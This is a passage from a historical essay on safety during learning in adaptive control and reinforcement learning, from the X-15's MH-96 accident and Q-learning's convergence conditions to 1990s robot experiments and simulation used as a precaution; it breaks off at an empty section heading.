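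Investigators agree that the MH-96 adaptive system contributed to the accident but differ over how much. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board blamed the loss of heading on distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, and the break-up on the MH-96. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give more weight to the untested experiment and to ground controllers, who could probably have saved the flight by aborting it when the first malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had switched the MH-96 off, as the procedure for manual control required, but they list the system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a known problem. Milton Thompson and Welsh conclude that several other design changes would have prevented the crash, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be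 absolved" because in theory it should have coped with such conditions.

The X-15 had a simulator, and its engineers used it to make flights safer. But Orr told NASA (2015) that designers who relied on simulation alone might never have found the oscillation that led to the loss of the aircraft. Orr's team analysed the oscillation using the describing function, an older mathematical approximation that predicts when a nonlinear control system will oscillate.

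### Proofs of stability

From about 1970, researchers in adaptive control turned from performance to stability. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, attribute this to "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between the two, from the X-15 and many other projects. A small example shows what a stability proof can offer. Let $x$ be a machine's deviation from its target, with

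$$\dot x = a x + u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \dot k = x^2.$$

The dot means rate of change, and $a$ is an unknown positive number, so without control the deviation grows. The controller raises its gain $k$ for as long as any deviation remains. From these equations,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[x^2 + (k-a)^2\right] = 2(a-k)x^2 + 2(k-a)x^2 = 0,$$

so the quantity in brackets never changes. The gain can therefore rise only so far, and it stops rising only when $x$ has gone to zero. The controller always succeeds, whatever the value of $a$, and it never needs a failure to learn from.

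The same equation limits how large the deviation can grow before it dies away. If $a = 3$, $k$ starts at zero and $x$ starts at 0.1, the deviation can reach about 3, or thirty times its initial size, before it shrinks. An engineer who knows the largest plausible $a$ can calculate this limit in advance, but a deviation within the limit may still damage the machine. Stability means only that the deviation stays bounded and, here, that it dies away, while safety during learning requires the bound to be small enough that nothing breaks.

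By 1980 several groups, including Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, had proved stability for much more general systems. These proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of the machine's equations and lacked only the numbers in them. In papers of 1982 and 1985, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that adaptive controllers could become unstable when that assumption was wrong. In one of their examples, the designer believes that the machine follows a simple equation like the one above, for which a high gain is never a problem. The actual machine also has fast internal motion that the equation omits, and a feedback gain above about 17 makes it unstable. A small persistent disturbance is enough to push the gain past that limit, because the error never quite disappears and the controller keeps raising the gain. Much of the later work in the field tried to make adaptive controllers robust to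 such omissions.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with a modern, provably stable controller. The simulated aircraft recovered from a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, but it did not recover with their reconstruction of the MH-96. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a provably stable controller. The simulation cannot establish this, because the 80% loss was their own stand-in for the electrical fault, and the simulated aircraft with the MH-96 never came out of the spin, whereas the real one did and then broke up.

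### What the founders of RL knew

The founders of RL knew this literature. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, which Sutton, Barto and Williams wrote for a 1991 control engineering conference, cites Berry and Fristedt's book on bandits, work on learning control from 1970, and several papers on the adaptive control of Markov processes. One of those papers, from 1988, has Feldbaum's problem, the trade-off between estimation and control, in its title.

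They divide control into two kinds. In tracking, the controller follows a path chosen in advance, and "stability is the key issue". In optimal control, it looks for the behaviour that scores best. They write that nearly all adaptive control dealt with tracking because it was easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers for many uses. They present RL as an adaptive method for optimal control. Their example is a two-legged robot whose designer cannot specify how each limb should move but can specify objectives, such as going forward, keeping its balance and "not damaging the robot".

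The paper therefore treats damage as one item in the score that the finished behaviour should optimize. It does not discuss how many times the robot might damage itself before learning to avoid it, and the successes it cites for RL with neural networks came from simulation. The paper also describes Sutton's Dyna, a program that learns from real experience and from a model of the world at once. An engineer could use such a model to try dangerous actions harmlessly, but the paper recommends Dyna as a way to combine learning with planning.

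Early RL researchers could not easily have borrowed the safeguards of adaptive control. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that adaptive control's powerful mathematics depends on smooth dynamics and a model with a fixed structure, in which only the parameters must be estimated. The 1983 pole balancer had no equations for the cart, only 162 boxes, so a proof like the one above could not be applied to it. Researchers brought stability methods into RL only later, by restoring some of that structure. The MH-96 was closer to RL, since it too worked without a detailed model and had no proof of stability, but it adjusted only one gain for each of three axes, between limits that engineers had tested. The clinical trials were simpler still, with two treatments to choose from and no sequence of actions to learn.

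A learner without such structure has to get the missing information from its trials. Sutton and colleagues focus on Q-learning, Christopher Watkins's 1989 method of estimating $Q(s,a)$. Watkins had shown that the estimates converge to the correct values if the learner continues to try every action in every state, which for a robot on a ledge includes driving off. They call this requirement a "weak condition" because any algorithm that could solve the problem would have to meet it.

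## Theory and successes that assumed unlimited retries, 1988 to 1996

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the full proof that Q-learning converges. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. A year earlier, Sutton, Barto and Williams had called this requirement a "weak condition". Watkins and Dayan wrote that it "may be considered a strong condition", though they too thought it unavoidable. The requirement covers harmful actions, so a learner that meets it must be able to recover from every kind of harm.

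### What the proof requires

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each state and action. When the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right].$$

The square brackets contain a new estimate of the return, made by adding the reward just received to the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The rule belongs to the family of temporal-difference methods that Sutton set out in 1988, and it works much like the critic in the 1983 pole balancer. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

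Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the learning rates shrink at the right speed. If $\alpha_i$ is the rate on the $i$th try of a particular action in a particular state, the rates for every such pair must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

The first sum ensures that experience eventually outweighs a bad initial guess, and the second ensures that random variation averages out. Setting $\alpha_i = 1/(i+1)$ meets both conditions and makes each estimate the average of the initial guess and the results so far. Because every rate is less than 1, the first sum can be infinite only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

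A physical learner starts each step wherever its last action left it, so to retry an action in an earlier state, it must first get back there. This is always possible in an ergodic environment, but in any other environment, someone has to put it back. Watkins and Dayan's proof allows for this by treating each step as a separate experiment, which need not begin where the last one ended. A simulator can start from any state, so it can easily retry any action.

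A set of online notes, also titled *Q-Learning*, states the condition in a form closer to ergodicity. In the long run, the exploring learner must spend a positive share of its time on every combination of state and action. A robot that can break beyond repair does not meet this condition, because once it breaks, it spends the rest of its time broken.

Watkins and Dayan also sketched a version of the proof without discounting, for tasks with goal states that the learner eventually reaches and cannot leave. Because the learner is certain to reach one, its total reward stays finite without a discount factor. Kaelbling and colleagues add that such tasks need a periodic reset. This theory treats a state with no exit as a convenient end to an episode, but a wrecked robot is also in a state with no exit.

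Later theorists extended the result without removing the need for retries. According to *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021), Tsitsiklis allowed a much more flexible order of updates in 1994, and Even-Dar and colleagues worked out more precise rates of convergence in 2003. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Tsitsiklis's proof and Watkins's under the same condition, that the learner tries each action in each state an infinite number of times.

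### A robot that breaks once in a hundred tries

Suppose a robot has two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 1, while the other breaks the robot with probability 0.01. The robot uses epsilon-greedy exploration with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the safe action has the higher estimated value. The robot chooses at random on 10% of steps, and half of those choices are the risky action, so it takes the risky action on 5% of steps. The chance of a break on any step is therefore $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$, or about 50 breaks in 100,000 steps. In a simulator, that means 50 resets. A physical robot that nobody repairs has a 37% chance of still working after 2,000 steps and less than a 1% chance after 10,000.

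As with Leo's falls, a penalty doesn't prevent the first break. Suppose the risky action earns a reward of 2 when it goes well, and the designer sets a reward of −1,000 for a break. Its average reward is then $0.99 \times 2 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -8.02$, far less than the safe action's. But until the first break, the learner has received only rewards of 2 from the risky action, so it prefers that action and takes it on 95% of steps. On average, it breaks after about 105 steps.

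The effect of a break on the learner's estimate depends on the learning rate. With a fixed rate of 0.1, ignoring later states, the estimate drops from 2 to about −98. Each try without a break then closes a tenth of the gap to 2, so after 44 of them the estimate is above 1 and the learner prefers the risky action again. It has a 64% chance of getting through those 44 tries without a break. If it uses the shrinking rates above and first breaks on its hundredth try, the estimate falls to about −8. It would then need some 900 tries without a break to prefer the risky action again, and the chance of that is about one in 9,000. Shrinking rates therefore prevent a lot of later damage, but only because the estimate keeps reflecting the earlier break.

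If the designer shrinks $\varepsilon$ to $1/t$ at step $t$ and the safe action looks better throughout, the robot takes the risky action about six times in 100,000 steps and has a 94% chance of never breaking in that time. In theory it will still try the risky action infinitely often and so is certain to break eventually, but the chance of a break reaches one half only after about $10^{60}$ steps. The danger to an actual robot therefore comes from the number of tries it needs to learn something useful in a reasonable time, not from the convergence condition alone.

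Even simple tasks took many steps to learn. Kaelbling and colleagues report a test in a maze of 3,277 squares with four possible moves from each. Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge, or about 40 for every combination of square and move. Sutton's Dyna, which also learns a model of the maze, needed 62,000 steps. Prioritized sweeping, which focuses its computation on the parts of the model that have just changed, needed 28,000.

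All three programs explored by treating any square they had not yet visited as the goal, an approach researchers call "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In one maze that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, random exploration takes on the order of $2^n$ steps to first reach the goal, while a learner that treats every untried action as leading straight to the goal takes on the order of $n^2$. For $n = 20$, that is about a million steps against 400. Research on efficient exploration therefore favoured learners that headed for whatever they knew least about. This is harmless in a maze where the worst outcome is bumping into a wall, but dangerous on a ledge, where moving to an unvisited state may mean going over the edge.

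### Backgammon and elevators

The most impressive success of these years was TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing itself. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that it was meant to explore what neural networks could learn with temporal-difference methods. The network takes in a board position and produces a prediction $Y_t$ of how the game will end. After each move, the program changes the network's weights $w$ by

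$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t) \sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\, \nabla_w Y_k.$$

The difference $Y_{t+1} - Y_t$ is the change in the prediction from one position to the next. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how each weight affected an earlier prediction, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, weakens the correction for older positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction.

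The network chose the moves for both sides, and its weights were random at first. Early games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 for games between people. It picked up elementary tactics in the first few thousand games and more sophisticated ideas after tens of thousands. Kaelbling and colleagues list the results of three versions against top players:

| Version | Training games | Result |
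|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | lost by 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | lost by 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | lost by 1 point in 40 games |

Some of the improvement came from other changes, such as searching further ahead from version 2.0 on. Tech Monitor reported that the workstation could play about 300,000 games a month. At that speed, the longest training run would have taken around five months. Someone who played 20 games a day would need just over 200 years to play as many.

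TD-Gammon had no exploration rule and always made the move it rated highest. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this worked because a game of backgammon always ends, whatever the players do, and the dice ensure that every state occurs occasionally under any policy. Each new game starts from the opening position. The rules of backgammon therefore provide the resets and variety that Watkins and Dayan had to assume, although their proof covers only tables of estimates, not neural networks like TD-Gammon's.

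Like Samuel's checkers program, TD-Gammon played real games, so its many losses don't show that simulation hid any danger. Tesauro's advice about what to study next is better evidence. He considered robot control and financial trading, where researchers might not be able to simulate the whole environment. Simulation is faster, spares the learner from working out how motor commands turn into movement, and offers "a potentially unlimited amount of training experience". He concluded that the best way to make progress at first was to study tasks that researchers could mostly or entirely simulate. His reasons were speed and data, and he didn't mention damage.

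In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto also trained a controller, this time for four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building during the afternoon rush, when most passengers want to go down to the lobby. Each elevator had its own Q-learning program, which decided whether to stop at the next floor or carry on. The programs were trained to minimize the sum of the squared waiting times, so one very long wait counted for more than several short ones. Their choices were close to random at first and became less random during training.

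Each version of the controller trained on 60,000 hours of simulated time, which took four days of computing. If a real building has one such rush hour per working day, the same experience would take about 240 years to collect. The trained controller cut the average wait to 14.7 seconds, from 21.4 seconds with a method similar to the one many real elevators used. The share of passengers who waited more than a minute fell from 1.12% to 0.07%. These results come from the simulator, as do those in the longer version of the work, *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Crites and Barto, 1998).

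Crites and Barto ruled out some actions in advance. An elevator could not pass a floor where a passenger wanted to get off, or turn round until it had served everyone travelling in its current direction. They explained these two rules by what passengers expect, and added three more to give the programs some basic knowledge of the task. The programs therefore did not have to learn by trial and error not to carry passengers past their floors. Such rules are a simple way to keep harmful actions out of exploration, but Crites and Barto did not present them as a safety measure and had little reason to, since the worst their controller could do was keep people waiting.

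At least one system moved from simulation to real machinery. The 1996 survey describes how one co-author used RL to control the filling of food containers, with limits on how many could be underweight. In simulated experiments the system typically cut waste by a factor of ten, and several American factories then adopted it.

### What the 1996 survey noticed

The survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore shows that well-informed researchers knew by 1996 that mistakes during learning matter. It describes a well-known framework in machine learning theory in which the learner has a period "during which mistakes do not count" and is judged only afterwards, and says this is usually inappropriate for an agent with a long existence. It also describes guarantees of eventual convergence as "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", because a learner that quickly gets to 99% of the best performance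 may be preferable to one that reaches 100% slowly. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore preferred to measure regret, but conceded that results about it were hard to obtain.

They also pointed out that one of the field's standard objectives ignores early losses. This is the long-run average reward,

$$\lim_{h \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=0}^{h} r_t\right].$$

Suppose a robot breaks 50 times while learning, with a penalty of 1,000 each time, and then receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. The breaks reduce its average reward per step by 0.5 after 100,000 steps and by 0.0005 after 100 million, and in the limit they make no difference. A refinement called bias optimality uses early reward to choose between policies with the same average, but Kaelbling and colleagues noted that researchers did not yet understand its algorithms as well.

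The survey gives much less attention to physical harm. "Danger" and "dangerous" occur four times in total, but only one use concerns what exploration might do to the learner or its surroundings. Kaelbling and colleagues write that random exploration "might be dangerous", and in the same sentence discuss how inefficient it can be. The other three uses concern the learner's knowledge, such as the danger of overlooking a good action. "Damage" does not occur, and "safer" occurs once in the main text, where the survey cites work by Millán (1996) that used built-in reflexes to make robot learning "safer and more efficient".

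A word count can miss a concern that authors express in other terms, as it does just before the reference to Millán. Kaelbling and colleagues write there that agents with no knowledge may learn nothing because they wander aimlessly or are always "killed" immediately. They recommend programming reflexes that keep the agent alive until it has learned something better. Reflexes are one of five kinds of built-in knowledge they list as ways to make large problems learnable, along with demonstrations and dividing a task into parts. Survival therefore matters here mainly because a dead agent can't learn. They came to favor built-in knowledge partly because the applications they reviewed, several of them on physical robots, had all needed it.

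By 1996, leading researchers had a suitable measure of harm during learning and knew of at least one remedy. But they treated avoiding harm as part of the broader problem of learning quickly and collecting reward along the way, rather than as a separate research problem.

The first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, published in 1998, has an example in which exploration itself causes harm. A learner must cross a grid beside a cliff. A tutorial from Packt, a technical publisher, gives the rewards as -1 for each ordinary step and -100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the learner back to the start. The example compares Q-learning with Sarsa, a method from 1994. Sarsa replaces $\max_b Q(s',b)$ in the Q-learning update with $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the learner actually takes next, even if that action is random.

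Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff. That path is best for a learner that never moves at random, but this one is still exploring. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four directions, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square beside the cliff, or about 22% over the usual ten squares. Sarsa's estimates account for these falls, so it learns to walk further from the edge. *TD Learning*, an online demonstration, shows that Sarsa typically gets more reward during training, even though its path is longer.

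Kaelbling and colleagues had counted it as an advantage that Q-learning is "exploration insensitive", meaning that its estimates converge to the right values however the learner behaves while collecting data, as long as it tries everything often enough. The cliff example shows the drawback of estimates that leave out the risks of exploring. Although the example was about harm during learning, it worked in simulation and assumed unlimited retries, since the learner could fall any number of times.

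### Why guaranteed optimality puts a learner at risk

Much later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed how hard it is to do without retries. They considered a learner that might be in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The environment never restarts and need not be ergodic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They call a policy $\pi$ *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment,

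$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. This requirement is fairly weak in one respect, because it doesn't count past mistakes. A robot that has fallen into a ravine satisfies it by doing as well as any policy could from there.

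They proved that such a learner will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapacitated, meaning that it reaches a point after which it never has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Being unable to destroy itself doesn't limit a chess program, but an autopilot can't fly a plane without being able to crash it. The theorem assumes that no strategy can keep the reward close to the maximum forever in the actual environment.

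The proof starts by showing that the learner must try everything. Suppose it gets endless opportunities to drive off a ledge but does so only nine times. Another possible environment is identical except that the tenth drive off the ledge brings maximum reward forever. The learner would see the same things in both environments, so it would behave the same way in both and never make the tenth attempt. In the second environment it would then fall short of the best policy forever, which contradicts the guarantee. It must therefore make a tenth attempt, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on without end. If each attempt carries at least a probability $\delta$ of destruction, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\delta)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For the robot that breaks once in a hundred tries, $\delta = 0.01$.

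One of the three authors had wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question.

The theorem assumes that an agent must perform well in every computable environment, including absurd ones, and no robot designer needs that. It is relevant to the early theory because proofs like Watkins and Dayan's also guaranteed the best policy to a learner that knew nothing in advance. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity, meaning that every mistake is reversible, is riskier than most simplifications. An algorithm that assumes one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one that wrongly assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically. Moldovan and Abbeel had objected to the same assumption in 2012. The 2020 theorem applies to Inq, a learner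 that Cohen and colleagues had themselves presented in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). They wrote there that no existing RL agent had as strong an optimality guarantee.

Prior knowledge changes the result because it lets the learner leave some things untried. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a learner that starts with beliefs about its environment and updates them by Bayes' rule. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 ever after. The learner starts with a belief of 1/2 that the date will never come and 1/4 that it has already come, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it tries the second action once at the start and then uses whichever action is better, its expected value is at least

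$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 it would get without exploring. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. Its belief that the date will never come rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The learner does best to stop exploring, and accepts a small chance of missing the better action for ever. It has given up the guarantee, but it no longer has to try everything.

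A learner can also get its knowledge from someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it is likely to let a mentor choose the action. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They tested it on a simulated grid of 100 squares, where some squares held rewards and others held traps that gave a reward of −30 on every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two other agents with guarantees of optimality, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

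Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring if it generalizes wrongly from what it has seen. Its guarantee is also weaker than Watkins and Dayan's, since matching a poor mentor may fall far short of the best policy. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can study irreversible mistakes in a simulator just by programming traps that the agent can't escape.

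## Learning on physical robots, 1990 to 1999

In the 1990s several groups ran reinforcement learning on physical robots, which hit walls, dropped things and ran down their batteries. If researchers neglected safety during learning because they used simulators, these groups should have paid more attention to it. Some did, but they dealt with damage mostly through their choice of robot and hand-written code, and they usually worried more about how little practice a physical robot can get.

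### A robot that pushes boxes

At IBM, Mahadevan and Connell (1991) taught a robot called OBELIX to push boxes across a cluttered laboratory. OBELIX had a three-wheeled base 12 inches across, and the boxes were empty paper cartons about a foot wide. It could go forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. Eight sonar units estimated the distance to objects. A BUMP signal came on when something was right against the robot's front, and a STUCK signal came on when the drive motor drew too much current.

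The sensors produced 18 bits, giving $2^{18}$, or about 260,000, possible states. With five actions in each state, there were 1.3 million combinations, but a learning run lasted only 2,000 steps. OBELIX therefore had to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. One version of the program compared two states by adding up their differences, counting 5 for BUMP or STUCK, 2 for a nearby object and 1 for anything else. It treated the states as alike if the total was 2 or less, so nothing the robot learned on open floor affected what it did when it was stuck.

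Mahadevan and Connell split the task into three behaviours, each of which used Q-learning with its own rewards:

| Behaviour | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a box | +3 for moving forward and getting near an object | −1 for moving forward with nothing near |
| Pushing it | +1 for moving forward in contact | −3 for losing contact |
| Getting unstuck | +1 for getting free and moving forward | −3 for staying stuck |

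None of these penalties is for hitting a wall. Mahadevan and Connell thought collisions "very likely", and they wanted the robot to keep pushing each box until it jammed against something immovable. So they had the robot learn to recover from getting stuck, and gave that behaviour priority over finding and pushing boxes. A program that chose its actions at random did badly at finding and pushing boxes but well at getting unstuck, because random movement soon freed the robot. On Leo, by contrast, random actions caused falls and wore out the gears.

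OBELIX also took a random action on 10% of its steps, or about 200 times per run. Mahadevan and Connell added these random movements to satisfy the convergence condition for Q-learning, although 2,000 steps were far too few to meet it. They could accept this randomness because a small robot among empty cartons was unlikely to break anything.

With the three behaviours together, OBELIX kept pushing a box for 65 to 72 steps of a run, about twice as long as with a single learner rewarded only for pushing. Even this group gathered some of its data in a simulator, according to the abstract of a longer version of the work, *Automatic programming of behavior based robots using reinforcement learning*.

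### Forty attempts and twenty minutes

Stefan Schaal and Christopher Atkeson built a two-armed robot that learned to juggle a devil stick, a tapered stick that the juggler keeps in the air by hitting it from alternate sides. Kaelbling and colleagues report in their 1996 survey that after about 40 attempts the robot could keep juggling for hundreds of hits. A person typically needs about ten times as much practice to manage a few dozen hits.

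The robot needed few attempts because it learned a model of the stick. Six numbers described the state, and the robot had less than a fifth of a second for each decision. It used its past hits to estimate how an action changes the state. Close to any one state, such a model is roughly linear:

$$s_{t+1} \approx A s_t + B a_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the deviation from the state the juggler wants and $a_t$ is the adjustment to the next hit. Once the robot has estimates of $A$ and $B$, a standard method from control engineering, the linear-quadratic regulator, gives a rule $a_t = -K s_t$ that keeps the squared deviations and adjustments small. The robot did the heavier calculations between attempts, in pauses of 30 seconds or more. Every hit improved the model, including the hits before a drop, whereas the 1983 pole balancer learned nothing until its first failure.

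When an attempt failed, the stick fell. Forty failures with 30-second pauses take about 20 minutes, while Anderson's simulated network had dropped its pole about 8,000 times. Because the juggling robot needed few attempts, its learning was also safer, though Kaelbling and colleagues discuss it only as fast learning.

Maja Mataric's four mobile robots had even less time to learn, because each had a battery life of less than 20 minutes. Their job was to collect small disks in an enclosure and carry them to a destination. Mataric reduced an enormous state space to a few yes-or-no features of the sensor readings, and programmed "progress estimators", signals that divided the job into subtasks. The robots learned to do it almost as well as a simple hand-written controller. Kaelbling and colleagues mention no safeguard for the robots besides the enclosure. They write that these robots and OBELIX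 learned without deliberate exploration, always taking the action that looked best, although Mahadevan and Connell describe OBELIX as acting at random 10% of the time.

The survey concludes that without built-in knowledge, these systems would not have achieved anything worthwhile "within the finite lifetime of the robots". For the disk collectors, that lifetime was one battery charge. Working with physical robots did lead researchers to build in prior knowledge, which is the only way to avoid the first failures (section 1), but they did so mainly to save time.

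### Reflexes

José del R. Millán, at the European Commission's research centre in Italy, wrote more directly about safety during learning than any other roboticist of this period. In *Efficient reinforcement learning of navigation strategies in an autonomous robot*, Millán and Torras (1994) presented a robot that started with built-in reflexes and was therefore "operational from the very beginning". In *Rapid, safe, and incremental learning of navigation strategies*, Millán (1996) repeated this claim and added that "the learning process is safe".

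A reflex is a simple hand-written reaction, such as turning away from a nearby obstacle. It acts before the robot has learned anything about a situation, and learning can later replace it. *Continuous-Action Q-Learning* (Millán, Posenato and Dedieu, 2002) describes the mechanism in detail. It combines Q-learning with the reflexes from the 1996 work, which had used an actor and a critic.

The robot's memory consists of units, each of which covers a small region of possible sensor readings and stores a value $Q$ for every available action. The memory starts empty. After each action, the program looks for the unit nearest to the current readings. If that unit covers them, its values determine the next action. If no unit covers the readings, or if the last action led to a failure such as a collision, a reflex determines the next action instead. The program then creates a new unit for the situation.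 It gives the reflex's action a fixed value $k_q$ and every other action a random value between 0 and $k_q/2$, so the robot will repeat the reflex in the next similar situation.

Suppose $k_q$ is 1 and the reflex near a wall on the left is to turn hard right. The new unit gives "hard right" a value of 1, and "slight right" happens to get 0.45. If the hard turn takes the robot so far off course that its true value is only 0.3, then with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimated value falls below 0.45 after 15 tries. The robot then switches to the slight turn. If that causes a collision, the reflexes take control again. The reflexes only have to be acceptable enough to learn from. Millán and colleagues point out that efficient ones would be very hard to write.

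They also limited how far the robot could stray from what it already knew. Instead of occasionally picking any action at random, the robot could blend its best action $a_l$ with the actions on either side of it:

$$a = a_l + \frac{a_{l+1}-a_l}{2+(Q_l-Q_{l+1})^2} + \frac{a_{l-1}-a_l}{2+(Q_l-Q_{l-1})^2}.$$

If going straight ahead has a value of 1, turning 45 degrees right has 0.5 and turning 45 degrees left has 0, the robot steers $45/2.25 - 45/3 = 5$ degrees to the right. It can never steer more than halfway to the next action. The steering changes as the values change, so the robot tries new angles without ever swerving suddenly to the opposite side. Millán and colleagues wrote that exploring only near the best-known action minimizes the risk of collisions, though they considered epsilon-greedy good enough for practical purposes.

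Their robot, TESEO, was a Nomad 200, a wheeled research robot with 16 sonars, 16 infrared sensors and 20 touch sensors. In *Robot Navigation* (2002), Millán reports that robots with reflexes learned to navigate moderately complex offices efficiently in only a few minutes.

Learning described as "safe" could still include collisions. Under the second condition, the robot called its reflexes only after it had already failed. The 1996 robot also learned to avoid obstacles that its sensors could not detect, presumably by running into them. Collisions were acceptable indoors, where a robot that has bumped into a wall can turn and continue, but they would not have been acceptable for a helicopter.

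One remedy was to penalise the robot before it hit anything. Hailu (2001), in *Symbolic structures in numeric reinforcement for learning optimum robot trajectory*, used Millán's reflexes on a larger robot and adopted "virtual collisions" to make learning safe. When an infrared sensor received a strong enough reflection from an obstacle, the program gave the same penalty as for a real collision, −3, and reversed the robot. A smaller penalty began 30 centimetres from an obstacle and grew as the robot came closer. The robot could therefore learn to avoid walls without touching one. However, the strength of the reflection depended heavily on the obstacle's colour, so a dark wall might not have triggered a virtual collision in time.

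Millán and Hailu both put speed before safety when they listed the benefits of reflexes. Hailu called focused exploration the primary advantage and the removal of undesirable actions an added one. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh and colleagues also counted much faster learning among the benefits of carefully designing a robot's actions.

These safeguards had little effect on the theory. A Markov decision process can represent a bumper or a light chassis only through its transition probabilities, which the learner takes as given. Reflexes enter the algorithm only as starting values, and the proof that Q-learning converges holds for any starting values. A robot with good reflexes therefore has the same guarantee as a robot with none, even if the robot without reflexes is destroyed early in learning.

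### Simulation as a precaution

At the 1991 conference where Mahadevan and Connell presented OBELIX, Long-Ji Lin proposed that people teach robots by demonstration. In *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching*, Lin (1991) warned that trial and error is slow and "could be hazardous in a hostile environment", and argued that teaching would reduce both the time and the hazard.

In Lin's method, a person first guides the robot to its goal several times along efficient routes, and the robot learns its $Q$ values from these examples. Suppose a route takes ten steps, reaching the goal earns 100, and the discount factor is 0.9. After the robot learns from this example, the first step on the route has a value of $100 \times 0.9^9$, or about 39. This value directs the robot toward the goal from the start, whereas a robot with no examples would have to wander until it found the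 goal by chance. The guided robot still learns by trial and error afterwards, but its trials start near a route that works.

Lin's robot learned in a simulator. A real robot then used what the simulated one had learned, and Lin reported that it operated "quite successfully". The results in Lin's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*, also came from simulation. Yet Lin warned about hazards, while Mahadevan and Connell, who used a physical robot, treated collisions as routine. This is the opposite of what one would expect if working in simulation made researchers forget about danger. Two papers cannot establish a pattern, but other researchers had connected danger and simulation even more explicitly.

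In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) wrote that they trained their learner in a simulator because mistakes on real systems "may be costly or dangerous". They worked at a US Navy laboratory, and their learner had to steer a plane away from a missile. An episode ended when the missile hit the plane or ran out of speed. Escape earned 1,000 points, and a hit after $t$ seconds earned $10t$, so a plan that only delayed the hit still earned some points.

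Their program, SAMUEL, used a genetic algorithm. It tested many sets of if-then rules in the simulator, kept the more successful ones, and swapped rules between them to make new sets. Kaelbling and colleagues count this kind of search as one of the two main strategies for solving RL problems. Grefenstette and colleagues separated an "off-line" system, where the program could try anything, from an "on-line" system that would use only the best plan found so far, so that no untested plan would reach the real plane.

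Schultz and Grefenstette, in *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (1993), applied the same approach to two physical robots, which had to follow a moving object without hitting obstacles. They wrote that learning on a real system takes money and time and carries the "possibility of loss of or damage to the vehicle". They planned to train SAMUEL on both skills in simulation, starting with collision avoidance, and then measure the results on the robots.

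For these researchers, simulation was a safety measure. They had thought about the danger and believed they had dealt with it.

### The dispute over simulators

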